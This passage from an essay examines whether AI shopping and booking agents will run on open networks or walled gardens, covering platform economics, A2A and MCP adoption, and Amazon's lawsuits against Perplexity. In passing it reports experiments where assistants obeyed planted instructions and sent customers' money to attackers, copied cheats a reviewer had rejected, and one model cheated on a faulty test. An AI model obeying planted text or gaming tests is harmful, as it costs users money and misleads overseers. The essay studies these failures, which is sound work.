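The owner of a walled garden could scan messages for planted text, inspect businesses before admitting them, and accept only assistants whose models resist manipulation. In Bansal and colleagues' market, that last rule would have kept out the assistants that sent their customers' money to whoever planted an instruction. An open network admits any assistant, so it cannot apply this rule, and the diner may not know that her assistant is easy to manipulate.

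No experiment has tested a strict gatekeeper, though. Microsoft's internal platform was closed to outsiders and had reputation scores and rate limits, yet the malicious message spread. That is evidence against relying on membership alone, but we can learn little from it about how well thorough screening would work.

Assistants might also do some of the screening. *Agent Bazaar (2026)* trained a small model to act as a buyer in a simulated market. The buyer detected more than 87% of sellers using fake identities, even as the number of fake identities rose from three to six or seven. Anthropic tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, its Mythos 5 model made the right decision about 85% of the time, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%.

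But Anthropic's agents made ten to fifteen decisions and could check the sources against each other. A diner who books a restaurant once has no such record, though a marketplace owner does.

Removal is probably the owner's clearest advantage. Microsoft's malicious message stopped only when the agents ran out of permitted actions. An operator who noticed it could have frozen all six accounts, but nobody could do that across an open network. Walling off a marketplace can also stop an attack from spreading to other marketplaces. Vaid's results suggest acting early, since agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. He leaves it to future research whether deleting a cheat from the record would stop the copying.

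None of these experiments included insurance, so that part of the case rests on ordinary economics. A network owner that promises to refund lost deposits has a reason to prevent fraud. Card companies and insurers could offer similar cover on an open network, at least for payments they can reverse. On either kind of network, a refund cannot undo a leak of private information, such as a medical diagnosis.

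### The safety case for open standards

Anyone can read an open standard and look for mistakes in it, as a participant in the Web Bot Auth group did with its handling of keys. But this scrutiny doesn't always work quickly, as MCP's trouble with sessions showed.

Publishing the protocol lets outsiders test the agents, even though it doesn't reveal how they work. A researcher could send the same request to a thousand restaurants' agents and publish the results. In a marketplace, the owner could forbid this or expel her for trying.

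The other argument is that an open network has no single point of failure. Moltbook's exposed database shows how much can go wrong when one company holds everyone's keys. A closed marketplace with better engineers might never expose its database, but the damage would be much greater if it did, because the company might also hold payments and booking history.

An open network gets this protection only if its parts differ. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 independently picked the same name for their copy of a project. If most diners used the same two or three assistants, an attack that worked on one of them could reach a large share of the network, even if many restaurants ran their own servers. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test that gpt-5.6-luna cheated on, so a mixture of models might slow the spread, but a marketplace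 owner could admit a mixture as well.

The experiments therefore support claims about agents much better than claims about who should own the network. They show that some agents accept the first offer, miss each other's messages and obey planted text, and that clear procedures often help. None of them tested the same agents on both an open network and a walled garden. Bansal and colleagues have made their software public, so someone could start by running two copies of the market, one with a strict gatekeeper and one open, with the same dishonest restaurants in both.

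## Would firms open their agents to everyone?

Companies will choose a network mostly for its effect on their income, even if another treats customers better. A booking platform, a bistro, a diner and the maker of an AI assistant all want different things from an open network, and the platform has the most to lose.

### What a booking platform sells

A two-sided platform brings together two groups who want to deal with each other, such as diners and restaurants on OpenTable, and usually charges at least one of them. Each group prefers the platform with the most members of the other group. Because of this network effect, a new rival with a better website but no restaurants struggles to attract diners. Switching costs also protect the platform, because a restaurant that leaves may lose its reviews and have to retrain its staff.

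Rothschild and colleagues point out that these platforms create value partly by standardising how the two sides deal with each other. Amazon, for example, makes sellers follow its formats and policies and makes buyers use its search. Both sides accept its rules and rankings, and sellers pay referral fees, because so much trade happens there.

Easy communication between agents weakens this arrangement. If an assistant can question fifty restaurants in plain English, the diner no longer needs a website that offers the same booking form for all fifty. A restaurant that pays several pounds a table for that form may start to question the fee.

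Rothschild and colleagues write that agents that deal with each other directly could in principle remove the need for two-sided platforms. But they expect intermediaries to survive by selling other services, such as finding businesses, checking that they are genuine and resolving problems with deals. A travel company might still sell trusted suggestions, trip insurance and help with disputes. Customers could easily switch between intermediaries, however, so each would make less profit.

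They also predict more one-off purchases and fewer long-term customer relationships. An assistant could switch between Spotify and Pandora and pay only for what its user played, so the user wouldn't need to subscribe to both. It's less clear why the music services would agree. Subscriptions bring in money even in months when customers hardly listen, so companies that rely on them have a reason to keep such assistants out.

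### An invented platform makes its choice

Suppose an imaginary booking platform, Tafel, handles 100,000 bookings a month. It charges restaurants 5% of the bill, which averages £80, so it takes in £4 a booking, or £400,000 a month. Its managers have to decide whether to let outside AI assistants use the platform.

They expect 15,000 new bookings from people who never visit Tafel's website. They also expect to lose 25,000 of their current bookings, because an assistant that has found a restaurant through Tafel can contact the restaurant's own agent next time and avoid the fee. Tafel would be left with 90,000 bookings and £360,000 in fees, so it keeps its agent closed.

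Then a rival platform admits every assistant. If Tafel stays closed now, diners who like booking through an assistant will move to the rival and take 20,000 bookings with them. With every other figure unchanged, Tafel does better by opening:

| Tafel's choice | Before the rival opens | After the rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 100,000 bookings, £400,000 | 80,000 bookings, £320,000 |
| Admit every assistant | 90,000 bookings, £360,000 | 90,000 bookings, £360,000 |

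Let *N* be the new bookings that assistants would bring, *D* the bookings that Tafel would lose by staying closed, and *L* the present bookings that would go directly to restaurants if it opened. Tafel should open when *N* + *D* > *L*. At first *N* is 15,000, *D* is zero and *L* is 25,000, so Tafel should stay closed. It should open once *D* passes 10,000. The fee doesn't appear in the formula, because doubling it would double the income from either choice, but a higher fee can raise *L* by giving restaurants more reason to take bookings themselves.

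This suggests that small platforms will open first. A newcomer with 2,000 bookings can lose at most 2,000 and might gain many times that. A platform that nearly every diner uses could lose a lot of trade by opening and risks little by staying closed, because its diners have nowhere else to go.

Tafel's third option is to admit only two large assistants, whose makers agree by contract not to take its customers directly to restaurants. If the assistants brought 12,000 new bookings before the rival opened, Tafel would earn £448,000 from 112,000 bookings. Even if it paid the makers £1 for each new booking, it would keep £436,000, more than it could get from either choice in the table.

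Real platforms mostly seem to be doing something like this. OpenTable has arrangements with ChatGPT and Muse, and Resy bans bots but takes bookings from ChatGPT users.

Tafel would have a reasonable argument for keeping everyone else out. It spends money collecting reviews, checking menus and chasing diners who don't turn up. An assistant that picks a restaurant from Tafel's listings and then books directly uses that work without paying for it. If enough assistants did this, Tafel would have little reason to keep collecting reviews, and every assistant would then have worse information for choosing restaurants. Tafel could charge for searches instead of bookings, but an assistant's maker might pay for each answer once and reuse it many times.

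### The bistro, the diner and the assistant's maker

If the bistro gets 300 bookings a month through Tafel, it pays £1,200 in fees. Moving a third of those bookings to its own agent would save £400 a month, which is worthwhile if the agent costs less than that to run. The bistro could try this without leaving Tafel. Since an empty table earns nothing, the bistro would probably accept bookings from any assistant whose user paid a deposit. But a bistro doesn't write its own software, so it will offer whatever connections its reservation system includes, and the company that supplies the system may also be the platform that charges the fee.

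The diner benefits from an assistant that can reach every restaurant, but she may choose her assistant for other reasons. She might reasonably prefer one that reaches nine restaurants in ten and refunds her when it makes a mistake over one that reaches them all but gives no refunds. Her choice also has almost no effect on which network the restaurants join, so she has little reason to put up with a worse assistant for the sake of an open network.

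Whether a company would open its assistant to every other agent depends on the company's size. A new company needs an open network, because few businesses will negotiate a contract with the maker of an assistant that nobody uses. A company with hundreds of millions of users can get contracts, and once it has them, it benefits when new companies struggle to get their own.

Low switching costs may not keep intermediaries weak, mainly because the power to charge a fee may move from the platform to the assistant. Most diners will probably settle on one assistant, while a restaurant wants to reach all diners. Each assistant is then the only way to reach its own users, and its maker can charge restaurants for access even while competing fiercely with other makers for those users. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. It could make assistants free for diners but expensive for restaurants,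 which would pass on some of the cost through higher menu prices.

Easier communication between agents may even make the bottleneck worse. The woman in Rothschild and colleagues' example can easily change tax preparers, but her assistant now holds everything her old preparer knew, along with her diary and details of her allergies. That makes it hard to switch assistants unless she can take this information with her.

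This outcome is the walled garden that Rothschild and colleagues warn about. Their prediction of weak intermediaries therefore assumes an open network, so it isn't evidence that the network will be open.

Firms' behavior so far gives some support to both sides. OpenTable's bookings through ChatGPT have grown quickly, which gives OpenAI bargaining power. But few merchants joined Instant Checkout before OpenAI withdrew it, so ChatGPT's very large number of users wasn't enough to attract sellers.

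### Support on paper

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, and ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect work across their products. The announcement mentions production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but doesn't name any customers or give a number of tasks.

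These supporters have good reasons that don't depend on an open network. A cloud company earns money from whatever agents its customers run, so it gains by supporting every popular protocol. Business software firms have customers who buy from several of them and don't want to build the connections themselves. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) emphasises that the protocol spares customers this work. A manufacturer that pays both SAP and Salesforce can insist that their agents work together, but a diner can't make the same demand of a restaurant and an assistant's maker.

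Support for a protocol is also a poor guide to how much it is used. Edwards compared agent protocols as of 19 November 2026 by downloads, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and recent code changes. The protocols with the biggest announcements were often not the most used.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on the advertising news site PPC Land, gives a much lower count. The caption to its main picture reads "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption doesn't identify the 22 firms or define "use", which might mean publishing an Agent Card, selling software that supports A2A, or exchanging tasks with another company. The count doesn't seem to appear anywhere else. The explainer lists twelve cloud services, business software firms and agent frameworks that support A2A, so the five presumably come from a stricter test or a different group of companies. The figure is weak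 evidence because nobody can check it without the list of firms.

### Cards in the wild

Kin Lane, who works on the API catalogue APIs.io, searched for the cards directly. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) collected 22,341 web hosts from the catalogue in July and requested an Agent Card from each, at both the current well-known address and the old one. Of these hosts, 20,185 answered, but only 65 providers served a card, or about one for every 310 hosts that answered.

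Only 10 of the 65 cards passed all of Lane's checks, but some of the checks appear to have been out of date. They treated using `supportedInterfaces` and omitting `url` as errors, although version 1.0 of A2A had made that change. The number of valid cards was therefore probably higher than 10, though the total of 65 doesn't depend on the checks.

The numbers have grown quickly since then. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the catalogue's own page, listed 421 providers with cards in September. In November, Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card* (2026) reported 934 valid cards. Additions to the catalogue or corrections to the checks may explain some of the increase, but it is too large to dismiss.

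In November, Lane compared companies that have a card with their competitors. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reports that most of the companies he examined had only a generic card, with a single skill, from the service that hosts their documentation. A company may have such a card without anyone there having decided to deal with outside agents, much as Shopify's shops have Poppy files. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception, and its rivals Magic Eden and Rarible had nothing comparable. *SAP Published An A2A Agent* (Lane, 2026) reports that SAP also had an agent to show.

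The longest lists of skills in the September catalogue belonged mostly to small companies that sell services to other people's agents. Sirenic, for example, charges per call for company records from official registers in France and elsewhere in Europe. Another seller's prices start at a tenth of a cent, close to the tiny automatic payments that Rothschild and colleagues predicted. The pattern also fits the Tafel formula, since these companies have no existing trade to protect. The catalogue counts skills, not sales, so it doesn't show whether they have many customers.

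Even in the agent business, many companies offer services that agents can't use. *AI Agents has 1,016 providers and 41.0% of them are still human-only* (2026) covers the providers that APIs.io lists under "AI agents". By the catalogue's own measure, 417 of them offer services that only a person can use.

### Use between companies

A company that publishes a card invites other companies' agents to connect, but evidence that they do is hard to find. In Workday's *The Rise of Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Rao Surapaneni, who co-wrote Google's announcement of A2A, says the early focus was on agents inside one company, where everyone has the same sign-on and it is simpler to establish identity and trust. He expects agents to deal with other businesses next and with consumers after that, which is when a stranger's assistant might book a table.

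Dougherty (2026) recommends A2A and has built a tool for it, yet he writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that the protocol "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced work with several agents still happens on a single machine. This is one developer's impression, but he has no obvious reason to understate the protocol's use.

Online advertising ought to be an easier case than restaurants, because the buyers and sellers are professional firms that already trade by computer and a common standard would save them work. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising software company Adform, estimates that custom connections for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard. But the industry has two competing agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, and Schlosser says neither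 runs at scale (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

Saving 200 days or more should be a strong reason to adopt a standard. But there are two standards, and a firm that picks the losing one may have to redo the work, so it can make sense for each firm to wait even if waiting is bad for the industry as a whole. A bistro faces the same problem on a smaller scale, with much less money to risk on the wrong choice.

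### Most services may need only a tool

MCP has spread much further than A2A. According to a comparison on veda.ng, MCP's Python package has been downloaded 328 million times and A2A's 14 million, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Download counts differ from user counts because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and some kits for building agents install MCP automatically. The comparison lists only 803 downloads for A2A's JavaScript package, but it may have counted just one of the names under which the software is available.

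Many of the companies that run MCP servers are ones that assistants would want to reach. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* cites an unofficial registry with more than 18,000 MCP servers. At one event in May 2025, Asana, PayPal, Sentry and Webflow released servers that outside agents could connect to over the Internet.

Surapaneni's rule of thumb, in an article for The Information, is that MCP works well for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools, while A2A is for crossing the boundaries between groups. PayPal's server doesn't fit this rule well, because a customer's agent and PayPal are on opposite sides of that kind of boundary. Companies seem quite willing to deal with outsiders through tools.

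Competitors of companies with Agent Cards have often chosen MCP instead. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, put a card on its documentation, while Datadog and New Relic went with MCP, according to Lane's *Splunk Put An A2A Card On Its Agent Observability Docs* (2026). Some of the valid cards in Lane's July search led to MCP servers. One belonged to Phish.in, an archive of the band Phish's live recordings and a site with no evident need to negotiate. Lane concludes that providers want a standard way to describe themselves to agents and care much less about A2A's messages.

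Some requests, like the party of forty, do need an agent on the business's side. The Agentic AI Foundation has in mind work where that agent reasons over private information or uses several internal systems. Assessing an insurance claim would be an example. Booking a table for two, locating a parcel or checking the price of a train ticket wouldn't involve that kind of work, and such requests are probably far more common.

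So low use of A2A doesn't show that companies refuse to deal with outside agents. Many may have sensibly decided that a tool is cheaper and meets their needs. Such tools would give diners many of the benefits expected from a web of agents, but without much of the unscripted negotiation that Rothschild and colleagues expect to bring the largest gains.

### Open documents, closed doors

MCP's popularity doesn't show that the network is open either. Anyone can read the specification and set up a server without asking permission. OpenAI supports MCP in its developer kits and in ChatGPT's Developer Mode, so a technical diner might connect ChatGPT to the bistro's server herself. But ordinary users who ask ChatGPT for a table are sent to one of its three booking partners, so a bistro that belongs to none of them may never appear to them, even if it follows the protocol.

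An app directory inside a chat assistant works on the same principle. The rules for building an app may be public, but the assistant's maker decides which apps to list and which to suggest when someone asks about dinner. A browser's maker keeps no list of approved websites, so anyone who types in the bistro's address gets its page.

This combination suits the assistant's maker very well. A public protocol makes it cheap for thousands of businesses to build connections at their own expense, and control of the directory lets the maker choose among them and perhaps charge them later. A company can therefore give real help to an open standard and run a walled garden on top of it. (Whether a business can likewise shut out an assistant that its own customer has chosen is now a matter for the courts.)

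The directory also protects users. Someone who asks a chat assistant to book a table can't inspect an unfamiliar server, but the assistant's maker can remove fraudulent apps before she encounters them. A sensible compromise might be a reviewed list for ordinary use and an easy way to add any other business by its address, with a warning. The maker would keep most of its influence, since few people change a default, but a restaurant could at least send its regular customers a link to add it.

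Counts of members, downloads and cards would rise under both this arrangement and an open network, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. A better measure would be the share of restaurants that complete a booking for an assistant whose maker has no contract with them or their booking platform. Nobody seems to have published this figure, but a researcher could start collecting the data within a week by building an assistant and paying any deposits.

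## May a website turn away a user's agent?

Most businesses that offer nothing for agents still have a website, and a customer's assistant can try to use it the way the customer would. Some businesses object even when the customer is real, has an account and wants to spend money. American courts have started to decide whether a business can stop the assistant, but have so far answered only part of the question.

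### From polite notice to lawsuit

The politest way to keep an agent out is robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on a website that asks named programs to stay away from some or all of its pages. Asking one of OpenAI's programs to leave a whole site alone takes two lines:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

ChatGPT-User fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. According to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon had a rule against it in its robots.txt file by November 2025 and had already blocked the OpenAI crawler that collects training data. But the file works only if the AI company chooses to comply, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*.

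Bot detection doesn't depend on the visitor's goodwill, because the server itself looks for signs of a program, such as a network address with a bad reputation or requests sent faster than a person could send them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that this worked well until about 2024. Agents can now operate the customer's own browser, already logged in to her accounts, so their requests look much like hers. Site owners add new tests for humans and developers find ways to pass them, so both spend money without benefiting the customer.

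A site can also ban agents in its terms of service, as Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* do. This lets it punish the user as well as block the agent. The head of product at X, for example, threatened to ban people who experimented with automated access to the social network.

As a last resort, a site can sue for breach of contract, for trespass, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. Amazon began with the CFAA.

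### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes that when a user asks the Assistant to shop for an item, it takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

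SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store in about late 2024, before Comet existed, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Comet gave no sign that an agent was at work. Every browser names itself to websites in a short line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if Comet's string had mentioned it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

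Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet towards those losses.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided, after indicating that it was a close call. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for seven days to let Perplexity seek a longer delay, and the Ninth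 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Whose permission does the agent need?

Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. By her reasoning, an agent needs both.

She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that carrying on after a formal warning breaks the CFAA.

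Two later cases had narrowed the law without settling this point. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, about a company that collected public profiles, the Ninth Circuit limited the CFAA's reach over pages that anyone can read without logging in. The *hiQ* ruling helps an agent that reads a bistro's online menu, but not one that logs in to a customer's account.

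### The ruling of August 2026

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Smith, writing for three judges, concluded that it was the user who had entered Amazon's computers, and didn't decide whether the user's permission was enough.

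Smith relied on a description in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group, Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity. In that description, the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant then examines the page and may send information from it to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, and Smith treated it as a tool that the customer uses.

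Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout. Smith found no earlier case that fitted well. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve doubts about its meaning in favour of the accused. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity to enter without permission.

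The ruling is narrow. Smith considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. He left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still break the law. An agent whose browser runs in its maker's data centre contacts the shop directly. So if a customer gave two agents the same permission to buy the same shoes, only one of their makers might be liable. That may be a fair reading of a law against break-ins, but where an agent's browser runs is a strange basis for deciding which assistants people can use.

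### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicted with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depends on a particular account of how Comet works, so if a trial established different facts, Perplexity could still lose under the CFAA.

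Smith wrote in a footnote to the opinion that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The *hiQ* litigation suggests that this can work, because LinkedIn could enforce its ban on automated collection even where the hacking law didn't help. The terms bind the customer who accepted them, but it's less clear when they bind the company that made the customer's agent. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. Suing customers would be terrible publicity, so Amazon seems more likely to close their accounts.

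Trespass is a weaker option for Amazon. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company that compared auctions from crawling eBay, because its program generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. California's highest court later rejected Intel's trespass claim over mass emails that hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. An agent that buys one pair of shoes may burden Amazon's servers little more than a person would.

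A site can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Muse users began to see a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to let any of these agents in.

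### A right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, think the law should change. In July, while Chesney's injunction was on hold, they proposed three principles.

The first is *delegation*. Someone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent she has authorised, and the service should need a strong reason to block that agent. The agent has no rights of its own and only exercises hers. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, because turning the relative away overrides the patient. They also think a site should not choose a customer's agent, just as it should not choose her browser.

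One objection is that sites can forbid a customer to share her account with a friend, so they should be able to forbid her to share it with an agent. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, while an agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. But the agent's maker can benefit. Perplexity can gain subscribers from Comet's shopping feature, and it receives screenshots of what people look at. The reply works best for an agent that sends its maker only what the task requires.

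The second principle, *transparency*, applies to both sides. Sites would disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why. Agents would identify themselves and the people they act for, using methods like those in the earlier section on identity. Where a person could browse anonymously, her agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. Comet would have violated this principle because it didn't identify the Assistant.

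The third is *proportional restriction*. A site could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and would have to use the mildest measure that works. The restriction could not do more harm than good. Acceptable reasons would include preventing fraud, limiting server load, protecting other people's privacy and keeping a support group for humans only, but not protecting a company's competitive position.

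Pattison and colleagues suggest starting with existing consumer law. If a site sells a subscription as full access but secretly slows down the subscriber's agent, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception. They accept that the Commission can't create a general right of access, so they also want legislation that would require disclosure from both sides and set common standards for agents' credentials. It could also stop large platforms from blocking outside agents to push people towards their own.

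### The platforms' reasons

*Security.* An agent in a customer's account may see her address and past orders, and text planted on a product page could mislead it. Amazon would have to deal with any resulting fraud. But its evidence in court was thin. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert hadn't been able to reproduce the risks fully, and the only example on a shopping site was not from Amazon. Even so, the tests in the previous sections show that such attacks can succeed. Pattison and colleagues would let a site act on credible safety tests without waiting for an incident. Their main disagreement with Amazon is that they want the site to have to show that an agent is dangerous, while Amazon wants to decide for itself.

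*Server costs.* Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a person. The usual reply is that most automated traffic comes from programs collecting training data, which by one estimate produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. The proposed rules wouldn't protect those programs. Agents have become much more popular since then, though, so that ratio may be out of date. Either way, a site could limit or charge for heavy use without banning every agent.

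*Lost advertising.* SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon's real worry may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising if people stop looking at its pages. Perplexity made a similar accusation in court, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising justifies a ban, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But a newspaper can also refuse to show its articles to someone who uses one, so the comparison supports letting people try to use agents without obliging websites to serve them. A newspaper has a better case than Amazon for turning agents away, because Amazon still earns money when an agent buys something. Agents might eventually pay a newspaper a fraction of a penny per article, but the newspaper needs enough other income to survive until enough of them do.

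If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop may have to pay for the return and may get a bad review. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith was unsure how much customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it, and he found this harm too abstract to justify an injunction. Pattison and colleagues say little about who should pay for such mistakes. A rule that made the agent's maker pay would address much of the complaint and give makers a reason to be careful.

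Websites can claim a right to choose whom they deal with. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. American competition law gives this some support. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Many people would also sympathise with Dave Strauss, who told a caller's bot never to ring his restaurant again. He probably wouldn't expect to have to justify that refusal with evidence or show that it was proportionate.

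Pattison and colleagues answer that big platforms present themselves as neutral marketplaces when that helps them avoid liability, so they shouldn't also control how people reach the goods. This is a much better argument against Amazon than against Strauss. Amazon's block also costs its independent sellers some customers, and many of them wouldn't care who clicked the button. The three principles would be easier to defend if they bound only the largest platforms. (European law already gives some of those platforms extra duties to work with others, as a later section explains.)

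If sites remain free to refuse any agent, agents will get in mainly through deals between their developers and the sites. PPC Land's article includes a prediction that agent shopping will develop through narrow partnerships that favour the platforms. Such partnerships would be safer for customers in some ways, because the two companies would have agreed in advance how to handle passwords, refunds and mistakes. They would also exclude assistants whose developers are too small to negotiate them.

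### Cloudflare at the gate

Few restaurants or shops write their own bot detection. Many rely on Cloudflare, whose servers sit between visitors and many websites. It also offers any site Turnstile, a free test that checks whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare's choices therefore affect agents far more than any one shop's do.

In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni set out a position between Amazon's and Pattison's. They warn site owners about agents acting for paying customers: "Block it and you block your customer." They also report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed, which cost the owner money and achieve nothing. They propose letting each owner decide which agents to admit, block or charge. A publisher might block agents that take articles for free and admit those that pay.

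Like Pattison's approach, this separates good bots from bad ones, but a Cloudflare customer can turn away a good bot without giving a reason. Galilee and colleagues advise against doing so, mainly because it's bad for business. That may be enough to protect a user's agent at a small bistro, which wants the booking. But Amazon is big enough to turn away a customer's agent and expect her to come back without it.

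Cloudflare calls itself a neutral layer that every side can trust. The claim has some basis, since Cloudflare has no online shop of its own to protect and builds on open standards. But it sells tools for blocking agents and charging them, so it benefits when website owners think they need to control agents' access. Its default settings also matter, as they do for verifying agents' signatures, because few owners will change them.

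### Two tickets for a real fan

Scarce concert tickets are a hard case for both sides, because each purchase leaves fewer for everyone else. Suppose a hall has 2,000 tickets at £60 each, with a limit of two per person, and 20,000 people want them. One fan asks her assistant to buy two. She plans to go, and the assistant tells the site who it represents.

By the delegation principle, the fan may buy two tickets, so her assistant may too. But if the hall sells to whoever clicks first, an assistant that clicks within a tenth of a second beats every human. Fans without an assistant get nothing, and soon everyone needs one to have the same chance as before. Pattison and colleagues' argument covers only agents that do what their users could do themselves, and the fan couldn't click that fast. The hall has a good reason to keep assistants out of such a sale.

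The ticket seller could hold a draw instead. Everyone would register in advance, with or without an assistant, and 1,000 winners could each buy two tickets. Speed would no longer matter, so a ban on assistants would be hard to justify as the mildest measure that works.

The draw creates a different problem. A tout could pay 500 of the 20,000 entrants £5 each to register through his program. About 25 would win, giving him 50 tickets. If he resold them at £150 each, he would make a profit of £4,500 on the tickets, or £2,000 after paying his recruits. Checking for delegation wouldn't catch him, because every recruit would have authorised the program. The hall could print names on the tickets and check them at the door, but that would lengthen queues and prevent a fan who falls ill from giving her ticket to a friend. A closed marketplace might catch him more easily by comparing payment cards,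 as it could with fake reviews.

A ban on all agents wouldn't stop him either, because he would disguise his program. It would mostly block honest fans whose assistants identified themselves. But the hall has to act within minutes, and if a court later found the ban excessive, those fans would already have missed the concert.

The law on her assistant is unsettled. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software while RMG passed their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. Under the August ruling, the brokers might now count as the ones who gained access, but Goldman also suggests that the old case could help Amazon under other legal theories. The BOTS Act, a federal law of 2016, separately forbids getting around the controls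 that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits and the order of sale. An assistant that defeats such a control could therefore violate the Act even if it is buying two tickets for a real fan.

Most of the hall's argument doesn't apply to Amazon's sales of ordinary goods. When an agent buys running shoes that are in stock, nobody else goes without, so Amazon has to rely on its other reasons for keeping the agent out.

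## Who is writing the standards, and can they agree?

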